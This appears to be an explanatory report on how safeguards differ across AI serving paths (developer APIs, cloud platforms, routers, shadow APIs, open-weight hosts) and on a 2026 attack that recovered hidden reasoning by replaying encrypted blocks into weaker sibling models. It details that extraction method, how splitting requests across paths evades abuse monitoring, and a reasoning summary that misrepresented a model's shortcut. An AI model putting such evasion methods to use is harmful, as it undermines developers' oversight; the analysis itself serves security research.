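# How AI resellers and third-party API providers can leak what model developers restrict

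## How do requests reach a hosted AI model, and what do developers restrict?

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Businesses commonly use large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, this way. The strongest models need specialised hardware, and their developers usually keep the weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) private. A program uses a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). It sends a request containing the model's name, some text and some settings, and receives generated text in return.

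The organisation that trains a model, its developer, limits what customers can get from it. But several companies often sell access to the same model, and each puts its own servers, accounts and rules between the customer and the model. A limit that works for the developer's direct customers may therefore be weaker, out of date or missing for people who buy access elsewhere. This depends on the serving path, the chain of services between a user's request and the computer that runs the model. Each path ends in an endpoint, a network address where a company offers a named model.

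### The developer's own API

The shortest path is the first-party API, which the developer operates. For example, a retailer whose application answers customers' questions opens an account with the developer, receives a secret key and attaches it to every request. The developer's servers check the key, may screen the text, run the model version named in the request and may screen the answer before returning it. A single organisation therefore knows who holds the account, can read the text, decides which versions to offer, and can refuse a request or close the account.

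Developers also keep records. OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, and considers them necessary for enforcing its usage policies. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Its help page *Covered Models* explains that screening each request as it arrives is not enough because some forms of misuse can only be detected across many requests.

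### Cloud platforms

A cloud platform is an authorised company that offers a developer's model through its own accounts and infrastructure. A retailer that uses the model this way has its account with Amazon or Microsoft, which also bills it. Whether the developer sees the text going into and out of the model depends on the arrangement, and Anthropic's Claude models are sold under at least three different arrangements.

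Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models on Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the platform does not currently share customers' text with model developers. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, and AWS carries out that review. To use these models, customers must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Bedrock returns an error if their settings forbid this. AWS keeps nothing for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings.

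Several layers can stop a request on Amazon Bedrock. AWS lists the model's safeguards, the developer's acceptable-use policy and the platform's own abuse detection. The safeguards differ between model families and between versions. AWS is largely responsible for enforcing the policy on Bedrock, and it can suspend a customer's access, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

This division of labour is recent. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model launched in June, the only permitted setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Within months, the platform had taken over Anthropic's job of looking for misuse of the model on Bedrock.

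With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles authentication and billing, while Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages and processes the text outside the AWS boundary. New models and features arrive on the same day as on Anthropic's own API.

Microsoft Foundry is a third case. Anthropic operates the model inside Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The Azure option started with two models, and Anthropic directed customers who needed all API features, or a model not yet on Azure, to a second option on its own infrastructure. Even under the Azure option, automatic safeguards can flag text for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff, according to Microsoft documentation cited by InfoQ (2026).

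On all these platforms, customers choose a model version from the platform's list, which may differ from the developer's own. Anthropic applies its policies for covered models wherever those models are sold, but on Bedrock it has to rely on another company's staff and systems for part of the enforcement.

### Routers

A router forwards requests to one or more disclosed upstream providers through a single interface. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

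*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request from a retailer's application. The application sends the request with a credential the router issued. The router checks the credential, picks an upstream account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back and records the usage. The connection on each side of the router is encrypted, but the router has to decrypt the request to forward it, so the whole exchange exists inside the router as readable text.

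At least two organisations can now read the text and block it, and their storage rules can differ. By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts and responses. The exceptions are suspected child sexual abuse material, which it screens for in transit, and certain endpoints that keep text to prevent abuse. The upstream providers have their own retention policies.

The customer names a model, and the router chooses which provider serves it unless the customer specifies otherwise. OpenRouter weights each provider by effective price, speed and reliability, picks one at random according to those weights, and tries another if the first fails. Customers can fix the order of providers, forbid fallbacks or supply their own upstream key. Unless the customer asks to prevent it, a request may go to a provider that does not support all of its settings and ignores the ones it does not recognise.

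### Relays and shadow APIs

A relay is an unauthorised service that forwards many customers' requests through a pool of accounts. It can run the same software as a legitimate gateway. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, names two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, that have lawful uses but that resellers also use to spread traffic over pools of API keys.

The retailer's account is now with the relay, and the developer sees only the pooled account that the relay used. The developer can block the request or close that account, but it has no direct relationship with the person who wrote the prompt. The retailer knows little more than the developer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses "relay" for third-party API services more generally, points out that such a service can change the instructions, choose another model or edit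 the answer. The model name in the response doesn't reliably identify the model, because the intermediary controls that field too. When several intermediaries handle one request, the customer may notice a fault but be unable to tell who caused it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, use the term "shadow API" for third-party services that sell indirect access to proprietary models and get around the developers' regional limits. They contrast these services with documented channels on seven points:

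| Criterion | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream route | Public | Undocumented |
| Source of the credential | User's own upstream key | Intermediary's key |
| Legal entity | Verifiable company | Typically an individual |
| Registration | Entry in a business registry | Rarely disclosed |
| Legal documents | Terms of service, service-level agreement, privacy policy | Often absent |
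| Regional limits | Sells only in authorised regions | Bypasses the limits |
| Payment | Company invoice | Payment to an individual, for instance through Alipay or WeChat |

Authorised cloud platforms and disclosed routers are not shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues exclude Azure OpenAI, OpenRouter and self-hosted gateways that forward a user's own key. A service counts as a shadow API only if the seller both uses its own credentials or credits and leaves the upstream route undocumented. OpenRouter commonly sends requests under its own credentials, so the credentials criterion alone would not exclude it.

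Authorisation is separate from disclosure. A reseller is authorised if it has an agreement with the developer, such as those under which AWS and Microsoft sell Claude. Official terms of service prohibit customers from reselling their API keys. A relay is a way of carrying traffic, while a shadow API is a product whose route the buyer cannot see. A shadow API may use a relay, or it may serve a different model from the one advertised.

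### Companies that host open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Any company with suitable hardware can then download and serve the model, subject to its licence, without the developer needing to take part. The host holds the customer's account, sees the text, chooses the version and decides what to block. Microsoft, for example, provides the endpoint and acts as the data processor for certain models in its catalogue.

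Hosts can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. This saves memory but can degrade some answers, and OpenRouter lists hosts that serve the same open model at different levels of precision. Downloaded weights retain the refusals that the developer trained into them, at least until somebody modifies the weights, but they don't include any filter that the developer runs on its own servers.

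### The four kinds of restriction

Developers restrict harmful answers first of all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A mitigation is a measure against any specified use, disclosure or behaviour, including these. Developers may apply it through the model's training, through a classifier (a smaller program that labels text as harmful or harmless) or through enforcement after a classifier flags text. Mitigations can also hinder legitimate users. AWS concedes that these mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from a real business need, such as a police analyst's need to review threatening messages.

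Developers also restrict access to reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many recent models generate before the visible answer. They often withhold the trace or show only a summary. Some return an encrypted copy for the customer's software to store and send back.

Developers also limit API features that reveal internal information. The standard example is token probabilities. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes how likely every possible token is. An ordinary answer contains only the chosen tokens. The probabilities also show how the model ranked the alternatives, so an outsider can learn much more about the model from each request.

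Finally, developers restrict who may use a model. Some limits depend on location. Zhang and colleagues note that customers in China, Russia or Iran cannot reach OpenAI's official API directly. Anthropic disallows sales in unsupported regions. Other limits depend on the model's capability. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only to approved partners, while its Fable models are generally available, including on the three large cloud platforms.

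### Why developers hide reasoning, and the case for showing it

One reason developers restrict access to reasoning traces is distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. A competitor can learn more from each request if the trace is visible, because it can train its model on the steps used to solve a mathematics problem, for example, as well as the answer.

Developers treat distillation as a current threat. Anthropic claims to have observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a distillation campaign that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The number of exchanges does not establish how much hidden reasoning anyone obtained. Customers who want to respect developers' wishes can use an OpenRouter filter that limits a request to models whose developers allow distillation, but it is off by default.

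The other reason to hide the trace is that it can contain harmful content. A model may work through dangerous details in its trace and then decline to give them in its answer. If the developer trains and filters only the answer, a user who can see the trace would still get those details.

The argument for showing a model's reasoning is that it allows outside oversight. Researchers who can read the reasoning trace can look for signs that the model exploited a flaw in a test, or that the explanation in its answer differs from the reasoning before it. Without the trace, they have to rely on the developer's account. A trace can omit things that influenced the answer, but it still contains information that the answer lacks.

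These positions conflict less than they seem to. Oversight requires that some independent people can read traces, and a modest sample given to vetted examiners would be of little use for distillation. Public access is harder to reconcile with secrecy because competitors could also use the text that helps critics.

### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when a customer can get something through one serving path that the developer restricts on another path to the same model. To establish a leak, an investigator has to show both the restriction and the access.

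Differences in quality or price do not meet this test, because a slower or more expensive endpoint, or a less accurate quantised copy, does not release anything restricted. Wu and colleagues treat format conversion, caching and user-accepted fallbacks as normal operation, and caution that a difference from the official answers does not by itself prove a breach of terms.

Substitution is not a leak either. A seller who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one cheats the buyer, but if the cheap model answers a question that the expensive one would refuse, the expensive model's protections have not failed. A leak must also break a restriction that the developer set. Wu and colleagues found services that returned tool calls (instructions for the customer's software to run some function) even though the request had disabled them, but the customer had set that restriction.

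Open weights are a borderline case. The definition applies if a developer filters certain answers on its own API and another host serves the same weights without the filter. But the developer gave up control of that filter when it published the weights, so the host may not have broken any rule.

According to AWS, certain business customers using Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock are exempt from record-keeping until the end of 2026. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers for these customers, so the exemption alone does not release restricted answers. But the records are meant to catch misuse spread over many requests, so a leak would be harder to notice without them.

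## Why does a fix on one serving path not always cover the others?

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models sometimes gives dangerous laboratory instructions. It could retrain the model to refuse, put a filter around it, or close the accounts of people who ask. Each of these changes applies only to particular computers, which different companies run. A fix therefore reaches another serving path only if that path depends on the computers the developer changed, or if the company running it makes the change too.

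### Where mitigations operate

Refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so every path that serves those weights includes them. But retraining produces new weights, usually sold as a new version. Each platform has to add that version, and customers have to change the model name in their software.

Input and output classifiers run beside the model, on the servers of whoever operates it. Anthropic can change a classifier directly on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS and on both versions of its Microsoft Foundry service. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, so they would presumably have to give AWS the new classifier and wait for AWS to install it. Google Cloud has both arrangements. Google operates one service, described in Anthropic's *Claude Models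 on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and Anthropic manages another.

Limits on API features depend on the code that reads each request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, so the rule excludes token probabilities for that model altogether. AWS sells Astra through OpenAI's Responses and Chat Completions formats and through Bedrock's Converse interface, so the limit has to work in all three.

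Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. When the customer's software sends the encrypted block back with a later request, a server with the right key decrypts it. If the developer replaces the key, the fix covers only the servers that receive the new one, and customers still hold blocks made with the old one. Rejecting those blocks immediately would interrupt conversations in progress, so an operator has a reason to accept them for a while. If several related models accept the same blocks, a flaw in any one of them can expose the full reasoning.

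Account rules carry over least well from one serving path to another. Closing an account on Anthropic's own API does not close the same person's AWS account. In June 2026, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive, InfoQ reported.

Developers can still enforce an account rule on a platform if the platform cooperates. Bedrock requires verification for the Claude Mythos models. On Foundry, Microsoft lets Anthropic alone decide who can use Claude Mythos Preview. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, only eligible customers can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for finding and reproducing software vulnerabilities.

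| Where the mitigation operates | What gets a change automatically | What needs separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any path that already serves the new version | Hosts add the version, customers switch to it and hosts retire the old one |
| Input and output classifiers | Paths on which the developer runs the model | A platform that runs the model installs the update |
| API features | Paths that use the developer's own API code | Each operator updates every interface it offers |
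| Encryption keys | Servers that take their keys from the developer | Operators with separate keys replace them and stop accepting old blocks |
| Account rules | Accounts that the developer issued | Each platform, router or relay applies the rule to its own customers |

Routers and relays inherit many fixes because they forward requests to someone else's servers. If Anthropic updates a classifier on its own API, the updated classifier also screens requests that arrive through a router. But if the router can choose between several upstream providers, it may send the same prompt to an updated path today and an older one tomorrow.

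### Older versions and delayed rollout

A safer version of a model does little good on a path that still sells the old one. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, partners set the retirement dates on platforms they operate, and these dates can differ from Anthropic's. Bedrock still lists Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic labels as deprecated, meaning that they work but customers are supposed to move off them. Google lists both, along with Claude Opus 4. Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement schedule and lists none of the three, though it may have either retired them or never sold them.

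A developer cannot assume that a restriction introduced with new models also covers older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic began summarizing reasoning with the Claude 4 models. While a platform sold both, a customer could still read Claude's complete reasoning by choosing the older model. This was not a leak, because Anthropic had not restricted that model's trace.

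Platforms have good reason to keep old versions, because businesses test their software against a particular model and a replacement can change the answers in ways that break that software. AWS promises to keep GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, a year after its launch on Bedrock, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI released a retrained version in the spring, AWS's customers could normally keep using the original for months. The revocation of Claude Fable 5 in June suggests that a platform can withdraw a model much faster when the developer asks it to.

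Some customers cannot easily switch to a newer model. Google's regional endpoints, which process each request in one named region, serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Newer models are available only through endpoints that may process a request anywhere in the United States, anywhere in the European Union, or anywhere in the world. A hospital legally required to keep patient records in a single region would therefore have to stay on an older Claude model and go without any safety improvements in newer ones.

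Platforms can also add a new model days after its developer releases it. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is dated 8 September, five days after OpenAI released the model. Services that Anthropic operates on other companies' clouds tend to be quicker. Anthropic promises all models at launch on the service it manages on Google Cloud (*Claude on Google Cloud*), and says its platform on AWS usually gets updates the same day, while Bedrock follows a separate release schedule (*Claude Platform on AWS*).

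The schedule can also differ within one platform. Bedrock has two endpoints for Claude, and only the older one offers Claude Fable 5.2. On Foundry, the Azure-hosted version of Claude supports only the basic editions of the web search and web fetch tools, while the Anthropic-hosted version has later ones.

A late model launch matters when the new version contains the fix. The delay is not dangerous in itself, since nobody can misuse a model they cannot reach.

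Delay can also make a platform stricter than the developer's own service. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals do work that Anthropic's filters would otherwise block. An earlier version of Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page stated that the programme was not supported on Google Cloud, but the current version explains how to enrol. Until support was added, a verified professional had fewer permissions on Google's platform than on Anthropic's.

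### Settings that customers control

Some protections depend on the customer's choices. AWS suggests that businesses add their own input filters in production to spot harmful content or suspicious users early. Such a filter covers only the application the business built, not other accounts on the same platform, so a model developer cannot count on it to restrict every user. Testers also have to record whether any optional filters were on, because differences between two platforms' results may come from customer settings rather than the platforms themselves.

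Google Cloud monitors the same Claude model differently depending on a setting. Customers in the Cyber Verification Program turn on an option for Claude Opus 4.7 or later, and Google then logs all their prompts and responses. Without that option, those models fall outside Google's stricter monitoring rules. Closer supervision is a reasonable condition for doing more sensitive work. But anyone comparing safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 on Google Cloud needs to know whether the option is on.

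Bedrock's retention setting applies to one Region (a geographic group of data centres) at a time, so a company that forbids storage of its prompts in Oregon has not forbidden it in Ireland. InfoQ also found that AWS records changes to the setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team whose alerts cover only the ordinary source will miss them.

### Features as separate routes for text

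Platforms also differ in the features they offer around a model. This affects safety because each feature gives text another way into or out of the model. A web-fetch tool brings in pages written by strangers, which may contain hostile instructions. A code-execution tool returns the results of programs. A developer that designs a filter for ordinary conversation has to check that it also works on these routes.

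The tools available with a model can depend on where it is served. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ten tools for the model on OpenAI's own API, including web search, a code interpreter and computer use. Claude on Amazon Bedrock lacks Anthropic's server-run tools for web search, web fetch and code execution, so a flaw in one of those tools would not affect Bedrock customers. But if those customers build their own substitute, Anthropic's fix to the original tool won't protect it.

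Differences in features between serving paths can also mislead someone comparing refusals. Anthropic's server-side fallback lets a customer automatically send refused requests to another model. According to Anthropic's *Features overview*, only the Claude API offers this. A tester who switched it on would get an answer from the Claude API and a refusal from Bedrock, even if the same classifier had stopped the original request on both. Anthropic's own API would seem less restrictive, although the answer came from a different model.

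### Separate records and divided responsibility

Suppose someone plans a fraud with a hundred prompts, each harmless on its own, and sends half through the Claude API and half through Bedrock. Anthropic keeps one half of the record and AWS keeps the other. Since AWS doesn't share stored text with model developers, neither company can see the whole pattern.

An earlier edition of AWS's abuse-detection page described a fully automated system that stored no prompts or answers, though AWS might share classifier statistics with developers. The current page no longer mentions sharing those statistics. AWS now keeps more data that it can examine, but the documents describe no routine way for Anthropic or OpenAI to learn from it.

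Storage periods also differ. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even for customers whose contracts otherwise prevent storage, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. AWS keeps stored traffic for at most 30 days. An investigator looking for a slow campaign would have far more history on Anthropic's own API.

A contract can change what the operator records even when the model and platform stay the same. Google may log suspicious prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days. But by default it exempts customers with a master agreement, a negotiated contract that large organisations often use.

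Anthropic recommends that customers on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry keep at least 30 days of their own logs. These logs would help a company trace a stolen key or an employee's misconduct, but they are much less useful if the company itself is misusing the model.

Customers can also easily misjudge who can fix a fault. Two customers may both think of themselves as buying Claude from a cloud company, but the same repair may depend on Anthropic's engineers if they use Foundry and on AWS's engineers if they use Bedrock.

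### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls updates to the copies that others host. If it later trains a safer version, it can publish the new weights and ask hosts to switch, but each host decides whether to download, test and deploy them. The old weights keep working because running them does not depend on the developer.

A licence could require hosts to replace a faulty version, and the developer could sue a host that didn't. But this works only if the licence contained that term when the host obtained the weights, and only against a host the developer can identify and take to court. Anyone with a private copy can keep running the faulty version unnoticed.

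Reputable hosts have reasons to update, including pressure from customers and the risk of bad publicity. But they must pay to test the new version and repeat any quantisation or further training they did on the old weights. They may also lose users who disliked the old model's refusals if the new one refuses more.

AWS and Google Cloud monitor OpenAI's open-weight models less closely than its other models. AWS keeps flagged traffic from the other models for up to 30 days but exempts the four open-weight models it lists, including gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud reserves its stricter monitoring of OpenAI models for the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Neither company explains the choice in its documentation. They may consider the open models less dangerous. Monitoring these models also achieves less because a determined user can run the same weights on private hardware.

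### The same two models on different platforms

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are good test cases because they are powerful enough for their developers to attach special conditions, and several companies sell each of them. The comparison of Claude Fable 5 below uses documentation from Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud. The Google column describes the service Google operates on its Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI.

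| Claude Fable 5 | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure |
| Retention | 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Who monitors for abuse | Anthropic | AWS, including possible human review | Google and the model provider, including possible review by Google staff | Anthropic |
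| Fallback after a refusal | On Anthropic's servers, if the customer enables it | In the customer's software | In the customer's software | In the customer's software |
| Web search | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web fetch and code execution | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Batch processing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who sets retirement dates | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |

Anthropic's retention rule is fairly consistent across the platforms, but they don't all enforce it the same way. The Claude API and Bedrock return an error if an organisation has not enabled retention, while Google requires an authorised person to accept an addendum for each project. Anthropic, AWS and Google all exempt approved customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the exemptions as a reversal after complaints from businesses, less than three months after Anthropic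 introduced the rule.

Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts in their documentation of who receives the stored text on Google Cloud. Google tells customers that they must share Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic states that the data stays in Google's environment. Google's page may describe an older arrangement, like the sharing requirement that AWS has since dropped. Until the companies correct the discrepancy, customers can't tell from the documentation whether Anthropic's investigators can see misuse on Google Cloud.

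For GPT-6 Astra, the companies differ most clearly in how much they record. *GPT-6 Astra*, an independent profile of the model, gives the retention terms for OpenAI's API.

| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept for abuse monitoring | Abuse-monitoring logs, for 30 days | Only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days |
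| Who keeps it | OpenAI | AWS | Google |
| Documented checks | OpenAI's abuse and misalignment monitoring | Automated abuse detection by AWS | Automated investigation by Google and the model provider; Google staff may assess flagged prompts |
| Exemption from storage | If OpenAI approves | Eligible customers can ask AWS | Some models, if the provider approves |

If no classifier flags any of the hundred harmless-looking prompts, Google will have a record of all of them and AWS will have none. Bedrock's arrangement gives ordinary customers more privacy but leaves less evidence of misuse that emerges gradually. However, AWS does keep all traffic for Claude Fable 5. The developers' conditions evidently account for much of the difference between models on a single platform.

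OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the people in charge of the model intended. The monitoring system checks behaviour after it happens and raises an alert when necessary. *Using GPT-6* doesn't specify whether this covers cloud platforms. AWS does not pass stored text to OpenAI, so AWS would probably have to run the monitor itself on Bedrock.

Microsoft's general terms for OpenAI models resemble OpenAI's own. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Azure OpenAI may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default, and that customers need Microsoft's approval for zero retention. This describes the service as a whole and may omit any special conditions for Astra.

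Platforms often refer customers to the developer for safety information. AWS's page on Astra links to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub, and Microsoft's guide refers customers to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's tests and safeguards. A developer's test results apply to the system it tested, so if that system included an output classifier, the results hold on Bedrock only if AWS runs an equivalent classifier with equivalent settings. The platform pages compared here do not give classifier versions or thresholds, so customers cannot check this there.

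None of these documented differences proves a leak, and several make the cloud path more restrictive. Somebody has to send comparable requests to each path and examine the responses to find out whether a path releases a forbidden answer.

### Why the average can hide the weakest path

A developer could take every precaution on its main paths and still leave one poorly protected. Imagine a model with four serving paths. The share of traffic and the rate at which restricted output appears are invented:

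| Path | Share of attempts | Restricted output appears in | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% of attempts | 0.70 percentage points |
| B | 20% | 1% of attempts | 0.20 percentage points |
| C | 9% | 1% of attempts | 0.09 percentage points |
| D | 1% | 60% of attempts | 0.60 percentage points |

The traffic-weighted rate is the sum of the last column, 1.59%. This is how often an attempt succeeds if people spread their attempts over the paths in these proportions. But someone who wants the restricted output and can choose any path will use D and succeed 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, five tries on A give about a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with about 99% on D.

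The average can also make a poor fix look almost as good as a better one. Suppose the developer halves the rate on A, B and C to 0.5%. The overall rate falls from 1.59% to about 1.1%, but the person using D still succeeds 60% of the time. Reducing D's rate to 1% instead would bring the overall rate down to 1%, only slightly lower, but would cut that person's success rate from 60% to 1%.

Traffic can also shift between paths. If word spread about D and half of all attempts went there, the overall rate would rise to 30.5%, even if the model and its filters stayed the same.

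The 60% figure applies only to people who know about D and can get an account there. The danger would be smaller if D accepted only a few vetted companies than if anyone with a payment card could sign up. A developer therefore needs to know the rate on each path and who can use that path.

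## How did hidden reasoning leak despite encryption?

A weak serving path can undo the protection on stronger ones, as path D did in the invented example above. In July 2026, researchers found a real weakness of this kind, but in a smaller model on the developer's own API. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt their models' reasoning traces so that customers can store but not read them. Without breaking the encryption, the researchers sent a strong model's encrypted trace to a less protected model from the same developer. The developer's server decrypted the trace as usual, and the researchers got the less protected model to write out the text.

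### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

Many model APIs keep no record of a conversation between requests, so the customer's software resends the earlier messages and answers with each new message, and the model reads everything again.

Suppose a retailer's application asks a model why a parcel is late. The model reasons about the problem, then asks the application to look up the order. The application sends the result in a new request. To continue where it stopped, the model needs its earlier reasoning, which the retailer isn't supposed to see. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers must therefore return every encrypted reasoning block unchanged while the model is using tools. Anthropic's server decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back into the text that the model reads.

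With encrypted blocks, the customer stores the reasoning and the developer only has to keep the key. Storing the reasoning on the developer's own servers would cost the developer money, and some customers' contracts forbid it from keeping their text.

Anthropic uses a different model to write the readable summary that can accompany the block, and no API display setting returns the full trace.

### What authenticated encryption guarantees

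By July 2026, none of these companies had published a detailed description of its blocks, so researchers inferred the design from what the servers accepted and rejected. The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard method that hides a message and also detects changes to it. The server seals a reasoning trace M like this:

(C, T) = Seal(K, N, A, M)

K is the secret key, and N is a nonce, a number the server should use only once. A is the associated data, extra information that need not be secret, such as a version number. The results are C, the encrypted trace, and T, the authentication tag, a short check value that depends on the key and everything in the block.

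When the customer sends the block back, the server uses K to check the tag. If the customer has changed even one character of C or A, the check fails and the server rejects the block. Without K, the customer can't read M or make a new block that the server would accept.

But an exact copy passes the check every time. The tag proves that a server with the key made the block, but it ties the block to a particular customer or conversation only if A contains those details and the server compares them with the new request. Similarly, anyone could use a genuine cinema ticket on any evening if it had no date on it.

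Encryption also stops protecting a message once the recipient decrypts it, and here the recipient is a language model that writes text for the customer.

### Blocks that worked in another conversation

The cryptographer Matthew Green described the first part of the problem in his May 2026 blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Changing a block always produced an error, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different session and even from a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from another of its models, while Claude models were less tolerant of this.

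Green inferred that each company was probably encrypting all its customers' reasoning with a single global key. That is the simplest explanation, though a server could also hold several keys and use a number in the block to pick one. Either way, the server wasn't checking which customer the block belonged to. Green pointed out that this matters to customers who forbid the developer to store their text, because their reasoning is stored on their own machines but encrypted with a key that the developer uses for everyone and rarely changes.

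A server might accept an encrypted block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the model had read the reasoning. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green then sent the encrypted block to a new session on another account, and the same number appeared in the answer, although it was not in the visible conversation.

He couldn't turn this into a reliable way of extracting secrets. If he told a model to think about something and keep it from the user, the model mostly obeyed, even after he moved the block to a new session. He still advised the companies to improve their key management so that blocks would not work across sessions or accounts.

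### How a weaker model exposed a stronger one's reasoning

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found the method that Green had lacked. They published it in August, after tests in early July on the Anthropic API, the OpenAI API and Google AI Studio, Google's own service for developers. They confirmed that blocks worked across sessions and users, and then tested which models accepted each other's blocks:

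| Model family | What the July 2026 tests found |
|---|---|
| Claude | Each tested model accepted blocks from all the others, except that only Claude Fable 5 accepted Claude Fable 5's blocks |
| GPT | The three GPT-5.6 models accepted each other's blocks and those of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini; each of these older models accepted only its own |
| Gemini | All six models in the comparison accepted each other's blocks |

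The Claude result is broader than Green's result from May. Anthropic may have changed its rules in between, or the two tests may have used different models.

The researchers had a strong model solve a problem and saved the encrypted block of reasoning that came with its answer. They then gave the block to the weakest compatible model in the same family and got it to copy out the reasoning. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, revealed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers train their strongest models to refuse such requests and put filters around those models. The smaller models had weaker defences, presumably because their own reasoning seemed less worth protecting.

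This also hid the extraction from anyone monitoring the strong model, who would have seen only a programming question and its answer. If the block came from a transcript somebody else had published, the strong model received no request.

Better training on the small model made the traces harder to extract. One fixed request worked for every Claude test in the length comparison described below. OpenAI's weakest suitable model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was more capable and harder to persuade, but the researchers still got the traces by varying their requests and trying repeatedly.

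The companies' central error was that their servers checked that each block was genuine but did not require it to come from the account, conversation or model in the current request. Some blocks included the name of the model that made them, but the servers still let other models read them.

Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer could limit this sharing. The other tested Claude models made no use of its blocks, so the researchers could not recover its reasoning by having a weaker Claude model read them.

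### How closely the recovered text matched

Nobody outside the companies has the original traces, so the researchers compared lengths instead. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported. Developers charge for these tokens, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* tells customers to use the reported figure to track their costs. The researchers then sent the recovered text back to the same model as ordinary input and noted its token count. They used the same model because different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

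The median ratio between the two counts was 1.00 for all three companies. Between 82% and 89% of recovered traces were within 5% of the original length, according to an online summary by Panfilov and colleagues. The recovered traces were about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see, so the small model had not just copied a summary.

However, two texts of the same length can have different content. If the small model drops one 50-token step and invents another of the same length, the count stays the same. The model's output also varies randomly between attempts. The comparison also requires exact token counts from the companies, which the researchers assumed because the companies use those counts for billing. Reading the text doesn't settle whether it is a faithful copy either. Some recovered GPT-5 reasoning was nearly unreadable even though its length matched exactly,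 and a reader could hardly tell a faithful copy of such text from a faulty one.

This uncertainty matters less to a competitor that wants to train a model, because training doesn't require perfect copies. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a small open model on reasoning they had reconstructed from another model's answers and summaries. The trained model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. The researchers estimated that copying out 10,000 long traces with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720.

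Accuracy matters more when the text serves as evidence of how a model works. In one recovered trace, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a problem from a mathematics competition and stated the correct answer before doing any work. The official summary described a step-by-step solution and mentioned neither fact. If the recovered text is accurate, the summary misled the customer. But this conclusion depends on a few words that a token count can't confirm.

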